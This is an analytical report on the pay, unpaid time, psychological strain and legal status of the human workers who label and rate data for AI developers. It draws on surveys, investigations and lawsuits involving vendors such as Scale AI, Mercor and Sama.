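| Specialist work in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish | Outlier, 2025 | $30 to $50 an hour | Advertised | CTV News |
| Expert work | Labelbox, 2025 | Over $90 an hour for about a fifth of contractors, over $120 for nearly a tenth | Vendor's figure | ForkLog |
| Evaluating scripts for OpenAI | A television writer, 2025–26 | $150 an hour | Contract rate | *I Work in Hollywood* |

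Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that vendors pay some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors hundreds of dollars an hour.

The price per task at the bottom of the table means little without the time each task takes. The Colombian figure comes from Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan data worker who labels from home. At five cents a task, she earns $9 an hour if each task takes 20 seconds, but only 60 cents an hour if each takes five minutes.

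AFP also reported that Remotasks, Scale AI's platform, pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale told AFP that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both claims can't be true of the same tasks, and AFP doesn't explain where the one-cent figure comes from.

### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Vendors advertise an hourly rate but seldom promise a number of hours. *I Work in Hollywood* is a first-person account by a writer who filled out 10 applications and spent 20 unpaid hours on tests before getting a first contract, at $52 an hour. The contract was supposed to provide 20 hours of work a week for two months, or about $8,300. It ended without notice after two weeks of 10 hours each, and the writer soon learned that such sudden endings were common. Counting the unpaid tests, the writer had earned about $1,040 for 40 hours, or $26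 an hour.

The next project paid $70 an hour, and the writer expected to earn $500 to $1,000 a week from it until Christmas. By December 1 it had brought in $180. When the tasks finally arrived, technical problems locked the writer out for a day, during which other people finished them all.

People who get steady projects can earn a lot, like the playwright making $10,000 a month. A Mercor contractor quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* expected never to make as much again. New applicants can't learn much from either case about what to expect, because nobody publishes how many people get that much work.

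Workers don't always receive what they have earned. Fuentes said one employer failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after updating its payroll software. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India earned $20 to $30 comparing chatbot answers for Outlier, which then suspended the account and paid nothing. Outlier did not answer the investigation's specific questions.

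### Who pays when a task goes wrong

Vendors pay by the hour, by the task, or only for work that a reviewer or customer approves. The payment method determines who loses money when a task takes too long or someone rejects the result. For example, a vendor that expects a rating task to take 20 minutes and wants to pay $15 an hour budgets $5 for the task.

| Method | The task takes 30 minutes | A reviewer rejects it | There are no tasks |
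|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour | The vendor pays $7.50 | The vendor still pays | The worker earns nothing, unless waiting is paid |
| By the task | The worker gets $5, or $10 an hour | The worker keeps the $5 | The worker earns nothing |
| On approval | The worker gets $5, or $10 an hour, if the work passes | The worker gets nothing | The worker earns nothing |

If each task takes 30 minutes and reviewers reject one in ten, pay on approval averages $9 an hour. Mechanical Turk worked this way.

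A time limit can remove the protection that hourly pay should give workers when a task takes longer than estimated. Outlier's tasks could expire unpaid, and workers told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier paid a reduced rate for overtime before a task expired. An American teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two faults, but fixed one and couldn't find the other before time ran out. The teacher stood to lose two hours' pay, whether the vendor had underestimated the task or its software had flagged a fault that wasn't there.

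### The survey of American data workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity provide the most complete figures on data workers' pay in the United States. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. AWU-CWA first tested the questions on its own members. The organisers recruited a convenience sample through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for American data workers in general.

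The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. The survey's figure of $22,620 for annual earnings is based on these medians, but it assumes work in all 52 weeks. The person with the median wage also may not be the one with the median hours.

| Kind of contract | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
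| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Contractors appear to do almost as well as full-time employees, though the figure for contractors is based on only 21 people. They also have no right to a minimum wage or overtime.

Much of the job was unpaid. The survey found that 85% of respondents had to stay on call when there were no tasks. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time. Fifty-three percent weren't paid for the tests that qualify people for a project, and 56% of contractors weren't paid for training. A Welocalize rater in Ohio said employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it.

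Of the respondents whom a vendor had suspended, 88% got no pay during the suspension. Suspended workers can also lose access to money they have already earned. One worker described a man whose account disappeared with nearly $1,000 in it, and who got the account back two years later.

A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer. Twenty-two percent had experienced homelessness because they couldn't afford housing, though it's unclear from the survey whether they were doing data work at the time. More than half had at least one other job, so a low income from data work doesn't always mean a low income overall.

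Some of the survey's published percentages don't match. It reports that 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, but the 63% who worried often and the 26% who worried sometimes add up to 89%. It gives the share of contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another, and describes the 31% who had been suspended as "nearly a quarter". It also puts unpaid training at 26% of all respondents, but its figures of 25% for employees and 56% for contractors would make about 31%. Skipped questions could explain some of this. The discrepancies are too small to change the general picture, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

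### Effective hourly pay

*Effective hourly pay* is a worker's earnings divided by all the hours the job takes, including unpaid waiting, training and testing. Someone with the survey's median wage and paid hours earns $435 a week. If that person also spends eight unpaid hours waiting, the calculation is

> (29 × $15) / (29 + 8) = $435 / 37 ≈ $11.76 an hour

With three unpaid hours of waiting instead of eight, a $15-an-hour job effectively pays $13.59 an hour, which is still below Missouri's 2025 minimum wage of $13.75. Only 22 respondents had worked out their effective pay, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are underpaid are probably more likely to calculate it.

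Workers outside the United States describe the same gap. John, who took a job with Outlier in Brighton, England, before starting a doctorate, earned $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which brought his effective pay down to $11.25 an hour. Other Outlier workers gave AlgorithmWatch rough estimates of $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany.

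The investigation also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the global South. On average, they worked 22.7 hours a week, and 7.8 of them (about 34%) were unpaid. John's unpaid share was 25%, and the calculation for the American worker with eight unpaid hours gives 22%.

### Pay cuts

Pay can also fall while the work stays the same. When Mercor replaced Lindsay's video-tagging project for Meta with Nova in November 2025, the hourly rate fell 24%, from $21 to $16. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* quotes the invitation to Nova, which promised "greater earning stability" and a higher cap on weekly hours. Someone who had worked 20 hours a week would need to work more than 26 at the new rate to earn the same $420. A contractor who moved to Nova said people had wanted to boycott it but couldn't afford to. Mercor called the information "inaccurate"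 without saying what was wrong.

Katya's third project at Mercor was almost identical to her first, except that she also had to find prompts the model couldn't handle. She had the same amount of time for this harder task but earned $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker interviewed for *你可能會是下個目標* said pay fell as projects continued.

Advertised rates seem to have fallen too. *I Work in Hollywood* reports offers of $150 an hour for experts and $35 to $75 for generalists in early 2025. A year later, expert jobs often paid $50, and some entry-level ones paid $16. These are one job seeker's observations, and listings may differ by profession. Labelbox, by contrast, predicted in 2025 that its top experts would earn $150 to $250 an hour within 18 months.

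Rates sometimes rise after workers organise. In 2023, people who rated Google's search results, some for as little as $10 an hour, won an immediate raise to $14.

### Checking Mercor's averages

Mercor's average rates are far above what Lindsay earned. In September 2025 Foody put the average at $95 an hour and said that Scale and Surge paid about $30. Mercor has since raised its figure to $105.

In October 2025 the company also claimed to pay more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, and it later raised the daily amount to $4 million. Divided among 30,000 people, $4 million is about $133 each, or 76 minutes of work at $105 an hour.

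A weekly calculation is fairer, because the 30,000 is a weekly count and many people take days off. If Mercor pays $4 million on each of seven days, the average contractor gets $933 a week, which is about nine hours at $105. If it pays that much only on weekdays, the average is $667, or a little over six hours. The claims are therefore compatible only if the average contractor works very little. If contractors averaged 20 hours a week, they would earn between $33 and $47 an hour.

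Mercor's average rate also depends on how the company calculates it. If one contractor works five hours at $200 an hour and another works 35 hours at $16, the average of their two rates is $108, but Mercor would have paid $1,560 for 40 hours, or $39 an hour. An average across job listings could be even further from what people earn, since a listing may lead to hardly any work.

Financial documents seen by The Information put Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, or about $3.4 million a day. Mercor can't have paid contractors $4 million every day from that revenue for long. It could have paid $4 million each weekday, which would have left about 16% of revenue for everything else. The $4 million figure might also describe a busier period.

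### What developers spend

Developers publish almost nothing about what they spend on human data, so most estimates come from people who sell it or invest in the sellers. According to *Feeding the machine*, investors and industry insiders put the total at more than $10 billion in 2025, the vast majority of it spent by about five companies. Their estimate is a rough guess, and a large market makes their own companies look more valuable.

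That total looks high next to the few figures for individual companies. If five developers accounted for nearly all of it, they would have spent close to $2 billion each, but ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and simulated work environments that year. The vendors' revenues are also modest by comparison. Scale expected $2 billion in 2025, some of it from software and government work, and Mercor took in about $360 million, judging by The Information's figures. Surge had passed $1 billion the year before. The gap is large, though smaller vendors and the developers' own staff could account for some of it.

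Spending has grown since. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Gross revenue normally includes the money a vendor passes on to its workers, so it measures customer spending rather than what the vendor keeps.

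Estimates for simulated work environments vary even more. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, puts Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year. The second figure covers fewer kinds of environment, but the gap also shows that actual spending can differ greatly from a budget under discussion.

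Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, give prices for individual orders. Most tasks in these environments cost a developer between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a detailed copy of a product such as Slack can cost $300,000. A developer pays four or five times as much if the vendor agrees not to sell the material to anyone else.

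These prices are consistent with what workers report. A rubric often takes 10 hours or more, so an expert paid $50 an hour would earn at least $500 for it, and the vendor also has to pay reviewers and managers. Developers have a reason to pay for good tasks because training on them is also expensive. Mechanize, a company that sells such environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task, most of which would be wasted if the task had a faulty grader.

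Forecasts are much higher. OpenAI expected to spend $8 billion a year on experts and environments by 2030. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* predicts that total data spending will exceed $100 billion a year by then, which would require about a dozen companies to each spend as much as OpenAI planned to.

### Does data cost more than computing?

Two works from 2025 conclude that human data costs, or ought to cost, more than the computing power used to train a model. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenues of vendors including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models released that year.

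The two figures differ in scope. Vendors' revenue includes data for experiments and for other customers, while the computing figure covers only each model's final training run, leaving out earlier failed runs and tests and the cost of building data centres. Zhu and Kang say they count only final runs, but a reader who sees just the title could easily take it as a claim about developers' whole budgets.

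They also examined MiniMax-M1, a model whose reinforcement learning cost about $500,000 in computing and used around 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, human-written data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. Even at $10 per example, it would have cost nearly three times as much as the computing. These estimates assume that people wrote every example, and examples produced by another model could have cost far less.

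Human data may cost more than the final training run and still be a small part of the total cost of developing a model. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The $1 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on experts and environments in 2025 would be about a tenth of its spending on research computing that year.

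*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 from scratch. Even at $3.85 an hour, the text for a model would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training it. Most of this is pretraining text, and developers seldom paid the people who wrote it. The paper argues that developers should compensate them, so its estimate is of money owed to those writers and gives little information about spending on raters.

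### Why pay varies so much

A developer that will pay $2,000 for a task could afford to pay most of its data workers more. A worker's pay depends mainly on their other options. A practising lawyer or surgeon can earn a good living elsewhere, so vendors must offer a high rate for a few evening hours. Fuentes has fewer options in Medellín, and the platforms can find people in many countries who will label data for cents.

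Qualifications raise pay only when a project needs them and the people who have them are hard to find. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the vendor had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that people with and without advanced degrees now did the same work. Screenwriters are skilled too, but so many are out of work that vendors can fill projects at much lower rates than they offered in early 2025.

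Local wages also matter within the United States. Kirn Gill, the Telus rater, earned $14 an hour in Missouri and expected to lose his job when the state's minimum wage rose to $15. Other workers can't easily take a job outside the home. A third of the survey's respondents reported a disability, and some stayed in data work because they could do it around illness or childcare. This flexibility helps them, but it also makes it easier for vendors to keep pay low, because people who need it have fewer other jobs to choose from.

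The small number of buyers also pushes pay down. Vendors depend on so few developers that losing one can mean losing a large part of their business. Appen, an Australian vendor that once got 80% of its revenue from five technology companies, has lost 97% of its peak market value. Such a vendor will find it easier to cut a rater's pay than to ask a developer for more money. The cut from $21 to $16 on Meta's project can't have been due to skill, since the same people were doing the same tasks.

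Developers can limit such cuts by setting a minimum rate themselves. Anthropic told AFP that it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. In that statement, it didn't say whether the minimum covers waiting and training. If it doesn't, a worker on the minimum with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones would effectively earn $12.54 an hour.

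## Harmful material and psychological strain

Some of the lowest-paid data workers spend their days reading about violence and sexual abuse. Developers need people to do this because models can't learn to refuse such material, or filters to catch it, without examples.

### Why people have to see it

GPT-3 sometimes repeated the violent and racist language in its training text. Perrigo (2023) writes in the Time magazine investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to go through that text by hand. OpenAI instead built a *classifier*, a program that learns from a smaller number of labelled passages to recognise similar ones. It used the classifier to catch harmful answers before ChatGPT's users saw them and to help clean the training data.

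The people who label the examples have to read them closely. One worker, for example, asked OpenAI how to label an explicit story that began with a rape but later made the victim's consent ambiguous. The documents Perrigo saw don't contain a reply.

Red-teamers, who test a model with provocative prompts, have to imagine harmful requests before writing them, whereas labellers read what strangers wrote.

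Workers also encounter grim material outside safety work. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to write autopsy reports from material that people have sorted and annotated. Raters comparing ordinary chatbot answers may also read messages from users who describe abuse or suicidal thoughts.

### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

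In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. About three dozen people in Kenya worked in three teams, which covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI sent them tens of thousands of passages, ranging from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

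Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed much of what he found:

| Point | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could only attend group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

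A rough calculation fits Sama's figure for the workload better than the workers' figures. OpenAI said the contracts came to about $150,000 in the end. At the agreed rate of $12.50 an hour, that would pay for 12,000 hours, or about 1,300 shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, which allows less than eight minutes for each, the teams would have labelled roughly 93,000 passages. The workers' figures imply between 200,000 and 333,000. But several people may have labelled the same passage, and workers may have missed their targets, so the calculation doesn't prove the workers wrong.

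All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality committed in front of a child.

Junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. OpenAI paid Sama an hourly rate six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

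In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI to collect sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, about 56 cents each, and some were listed in a billing document as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said it had never intended Sama to collect such images, there had been a miscommunication, and it had not opened them.

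Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama gave the image request as the reason, but employees said managers had blamed an earlier Time investigation into its moderation work for Facebook. Three days after the investigation was published, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the OpenAI work was ending. Both reasons may have played a part.

The cancellation ended the workers' exposure to the material, but most moved to lower-paid work without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. When Sama told the workers it no longer wanted to expose them to such content, they answered that the job was how they provided for their families.

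### The claims against Scale AI

Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, reports that six people who had worked on Scale AI's Outlier platform filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California on January 17, 2025. The suit concerned writing harmful material as well as reading it. They accused Scale AI, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem of negligence and of failing to describe accurately how disturbing the content would be.

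According to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*, the plaintiffs allege that they had to write prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, without adequate psychological support. *Tasked with Troubling Content*, advice to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, adds that some describe hours-long conversations in which the model kept generating follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios. They say they developed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety.

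The plaintiffs also claim *moral injury*, the harm that can follow when people act against deeply held values. The term fits this work because a tester may spend hours pretending to want something they find repellent.

Scale replied that workers could opt out, received warnings about sensitive content and had access to wellness resources. It also said it didn't take on projects involving child sexual abuse material. That doesn't necessarily contradict the plaintiffs, since a written prompt about child abuse might not count as such material.

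The allegations are unproven, and it is unclear whether or how the case has ended. Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million in a different case, but that settlement covered wage claims, as described in King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. A comparable suit by a TikTok moderator hired by contractors also left liability unresolved. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025) reports that the two sides settled on unspecified terms.

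### xAI's tutors and recent reports from Kenya

Employing raters directly doesn't shield them from this material. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that 12 of the more than 30 current and former xAI workers it interviewed had encountered sexually explicit content. Some had seen users ask for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. xAI lets its Grok chatbot produce sexual content that many competitors block, so its workers' exposure depends partly on the company's product choices.

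In Kenya, Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours at a stretch annotating pornography for a data-labelling company, then started a second job exchanging sexual messages with strangers as an AI companion. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, writes that after months of this he developed insomnia and PTSD and had trouble having sex with his wife. His account doesn't show which of the two jobs caused these problems. Asia has since left the industry and become secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better mental health services.

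Another Kenyan worker, Wambalo, told CBS News in 2024 that he had looked at "people being slaughtered" and at children being abused. He was training AI to remove such content from social media, so his job combined data labelling with moderation. Moderation is still in dispute in Nairobi. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in November that people who reviewed content for Meta there say the job damaged their mental health.

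### How strong the evidence is

The clearest medical evidence comes from social media moderators. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. They had volunteered for assessment as part of a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, so the diagnoses can't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general.

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German government's development agency, GIZ, covers Africa and South and Southeast Asia. It draws on existing research and consultations, and links repeated exposure to violent or abusive material to anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms of PTSD. The report discusses moderators together with data workers who handle sensitive material, so it does not measure the risk in post-training separately.

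How far these findings apply depends on the task. The Sama teams read abusive material all day, much as moderators do, so similar harm seems likely, though they worked with text rather than video. Comparing two answers about tax is very different work. Most raters fall somewhere in between, and direct evidence about them is scarce. Accounts from workers who have spoken to journalists or gone to court show that the work can cause serious harm, but not how often it does.

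### Could strain change the ratings?

A rater's distress might affect the model as well as the rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Such answers acknowledge the user's feelings in the first sentence, validate them unconditionally, and delay advice.

Suppose strained raters produce a fraction f of all the ratings, and strain raises their chance of picking the comforting answer by δ. The share of votes for that answer is then

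> p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the share it would have had without strain. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which adds 0.12 to the gap between the two answers' rewards. With a weak drift penalty (β = 0.1), the ideal solution for reinforcement learning would make the odds of the comforting answer 3.3 times as high. These numbers are only illustrations, as nobody has measured f or δ.

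Unlike careless clicks, strain would bias ratings in one direction, so collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the effect. Agreement checks could also miss it, because the judgments of raters who work the same shifts and see the same upsetting material might change in the same way.

Strain could affect preference data if workers compare answers about self-harm or violence, or if they label abusive text for one project and then compare answers for another. Public sources don't show how often the same people do both jobs.

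The predicted direction is the weakest part of the argument. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base this prediction partly on attachment theory, a psychological account of how distressed people seek closeness and safety. But an exhausted rater might just as easily lose patience with emotional answers, or choose the shorter answer to meet a time target.

They propose an audit that needs no access to raters. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts, and borderline cases such as a user who hints at suicide. A model answers each prompt at least five times. Software then measures how early validation appears, how much there is compared with advice, and how often the model refuses. A model that is simply friendlier should be warmer on every kind of prompt, whereas the hypothesis predicts a change mainly on the distressing ones.

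The planned pilot would apply these measures to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. It can't test the effect of human strain, because GPT-4o judged the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu 3. It could show only whether the measures work and whether preference training strengthens the pattern. Even a clear result might have other causes, such as a developer's decision to make its chatbot warmer.

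Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that strain changes preference raters' judgements, or that such changes have entered any particular model's training data. A better test would follow the same raters over time to see whether their choices shift as their exposure builds up. Vendors may hold the records needed for this, but outsiders don't. An experiment could also compare ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions, though it would need ethical review because it could distress people again.

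### What protects workers

Sama supposedly had most of the usual protections. OpenAI told Time it had understood that workers could get one-to-one counselling and refuse any task without penalty. It also believed Sama limited their exposure and gave sensitive material only to trained people. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for the workers' mental health support, so its account rests on what it understood Sama to be doing.

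**Opt-outs** help only people who can afford to use them. The bonus for explicit material made up almost 30% of a junior labeller's basic pay and bonus combined, so moving to another project meant a large pay cut. A freelancer may have no other project to move to. Workers also need an accurate warning beforehand to opt out, and the Outlier workers say they didn't get one.

Exposure limits need to be stated as numbers. OpenAI's statement mentioned a limit without giving a figure, and the dispute over 70 or 250 passages shows how much the number matters. Asia's eight-hour sessions suggest that some companies set no meaningful limit.

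Attending counselling can make it harder for workers to meet their targets. A worker who has to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift falls 17 to 28 passages behind during an hour with a counsellor, unless the employer lowers the target. One Sama worker said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. GIZ found that support from people trained to deal with trauma remains extremely limited, and that confidentiality agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm.

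**Machine pre-screening** uses a classifier to handle the obvious cases so that fewer people have to read them. Sama's workers had to read the material first to produce the labels that helped OpenAI build such a classifier. Screening also tends to leave people with the cases that are hardest for the software to classify, such as the story with ambiguous consent, which need the closest reading.

There is little evidence about how well any of this works for data workers. Sama and OpenAI told Time what support was supposed to be available, but not how many workers used it or whether it helped. Epstein Becker Green advises employers to offer opt-outs, training and medical monitoring. Monitoring could provide some of this evidence if vendors recorded workers' health before, during and after a project and published the results.

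## Employment law and collective action

Workers who read the same kind of violent text can have very different legal terms. The Kenyans who labelled it for OpenAI were employees of Sama, while the people suing over disturbing prompts on Outlier were independent contractors, formally self-employed and selling services to Scale AI.

### What depends on being an employee

As Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* explains, California law entitles employees, but not independent contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, prompt payment and repayment of business expenses. Clarkson represents workers suing Scale and Surge AI, but the vendors are unlikely to dispute this description of the law.

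A contractor in California who does 20 hours of tasks at $25 an hour and four hours of unpaid training earns $500. The vendor would have to pay an employee the same $500 plus at least the state minimum wage of $16.90 for each hour of training, which adds $67.60. If 10,000 people took the same training, those wages would cost the vendor $676,000. The vendor would also owe the employer's share of payroll taxes, which contractors have to cover themselves.

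American labour law protects employees who form a union, strike or tell colleagues what they earn. It doesn't protect independent contractors, who could also face accusations of price-fixing if they agree on a minimum rate.

*Misclassification* means treating a worker as an independent contractor when the law considers them an employee. Most of the wage suits against vendors allege it.

### California's three-part test

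California presumes that a worker is an employee. Under what lawyers call the *ABC test*, a company that disagrees has to prove all three of these points:

- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice.
- **B.** The work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C.** The worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A hypothetical rubric writer in Los Angeles chooses her own hours and works for three vendors. One of them gives her a target time for each rubric, takes screenshots of her computer and can drop her without notice.

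That vendor's best argument on control is that nobody tells her when to log in or which tasks to accept. Its detailed instructions don't prove control by themselves, since a freelance translator's client also specifies the result and can reject bad work. The argument is serious for someone who takes an occasional task from a dashboard, but it is weaker here because the vendor times her tasks and watches her screen, which a translator's client doesn't normally do.

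On part B, the vendor can argue that it is a technology company that introduces experts to AI developers, and that training models is the developers' business. Amazon could reasonably have argued this for Mechanical Turk, where customers posted the tasks and judged the results themselves. But a company that sells training data will struggle to show that producing the data is outside its usual business. If the vendor failed only this part, the rubric writer would still be an employee.

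Part C depends more on the individual. The vendor would point out that she works for two of its competitors, and that many of its recruits are established freelancers. But signing up with several vendors is different from running a business with its own clients. The business also has to do the same kind of work as the worker does for the vendor. Lindsay's work as a graphic designer, for example, has little in common with tagging Instagram videos. A self-employed lawyer who writes legal rubrics is a closer case.

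Vendors might do better under an exception to the ABC test. California exempts several professions, including doctors and lawyers, and applies an older test to them that weighs many factors. A court would have to decide whether a lawyer who grades a chatbot's answers is practising law. Federal wage law also weighs several factors, chiefly how much the worker depends on the company economically. A vendor can win even if some factors count against it, so the same job could make someone an employee under California law and a contractor under federal law.

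### The Scale AI settlement

In December 2024 Steve McKinney, who had worked through Outlier, sued Scale in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit also named HireArt, a staffing firm, and executives including Alexandr Wang.

McKinney alleged that Scale attracted people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and flexible schedules, then reduced or refused payment when tasks ran over their time limits, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). According to King & Siegel, a firm that represents employees, the complaint also described Scale's control as "Orwellian", alleging that its software took periodic screenshots and that the company moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Outlier workers gave similar accounts of time limits and pay to AlgorithmWatch and in the union survey, but no court has ruled on the allegations.

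Scale disputed the claims but, after mediation, agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. The settlement covers people who lived in California while they worked for Scale or its affiliate Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. The court has granted preliminary approval, which normally lets the parties notify workers and invite objections before the judge makes a final decision. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of final approval.

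The $12.5 million settlement equals about five days of Scale's 2024 revenue. Before legal fees, the average payment will be $1,250 if the settlement covers 10,000 people and $250 if it covers 50,000. King & Siegel reads the settlement as a sign that parts A and B of the ABC test are hard for a company like Scale to prove. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Because the case settled, it sets no precedent for other vendors' workers.

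Workers can't count on the federal government to bring such cases. On May 9, 2025, the Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale that it had begun under President Biden, Gazetteer SF reported. The same day, Chloe Agape, a former Scale employee, filed another wage suit against Scale and HireArt. She had started as a contractor in November 2023, and Scale had hired her full time by March.

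### Surge, Handshake and Mercor

Clarkson brought a similar suit against Surge on May 20, 2025. The suit alleges that Surge deliberately misclassified its annotators and gained a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). The claims include unpaid training and overtime. Invisible Technologies, another vendor, faces a proposed class action over unpaid overtime and minimum wages, and missed breaks, as described in Domb & Rauchwerger's *Jordan Crowley v. Invisible Technologies Inc*.

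Several contractors on OpenAI projects told Business Insider that Handshake had suspended them without warning over the winter of 2025–26 and refused to pay them for finished work. Handshake said they had broken their contracts, and its reasons allegedly included slow work and logging in from places the contract didn't allow. McCormack Law Firm, in *Locked Out of Work and Left Unpaid*, writes that companies often rely on the contract in this way. An employer can dismiss an employee for breaking a rule but still owes wages for the hours already worked. At least one contractor had sued Handshake over unpaid wages before these suspensions, and another reportedly recovered money it had withheld.

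A larger suit, *White v. Mercor*, was filed in a federal court in Texas on May 8, 2026. It alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). A month later, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). The judge doesn't appear to have ruled on the request yet. Mercor also faces several privacy suits.

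### How arbitration prevents a ruling for everyone

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Companies that require arbitration usually do so in the contract people accept before they start work, often with a promise not to join a class action. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce such agreements. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* that employers can use them to make employees bring claims individually.

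Suppose a vendor owes 30,000 workers $500 each. A law firm might take on their combined $15 million claim for a share of the winnings, but arguing a single $500 claim would cost more than $500. A worker who pursues one anyway and wins gets a decision, usually in private, that applies only to them, and the vendor can keep treating the other 29,999 as contractors.

Arbitration clauses are hard to get out of. In a wage case outside the data industry, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sent a worker named Turner's case to arbitration even though she said she had never seen the arbitration agreement before she sued and couldn't afford arbitration.

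The Supreme Court applied the arbitration exemption for some transport workers to local drivers who deliver goods on the last stretch of a longer journey (Duane Morris, *U.S. Supreme Court Delivers Arbitration Exemption To Last-Mile Local Drivers*). The driver in the case, Angelo Brock, collected baked goods from a warehouse in Colorado and delivered them within the state. Data workers don't transport anything, so the ruling probably won't help them.

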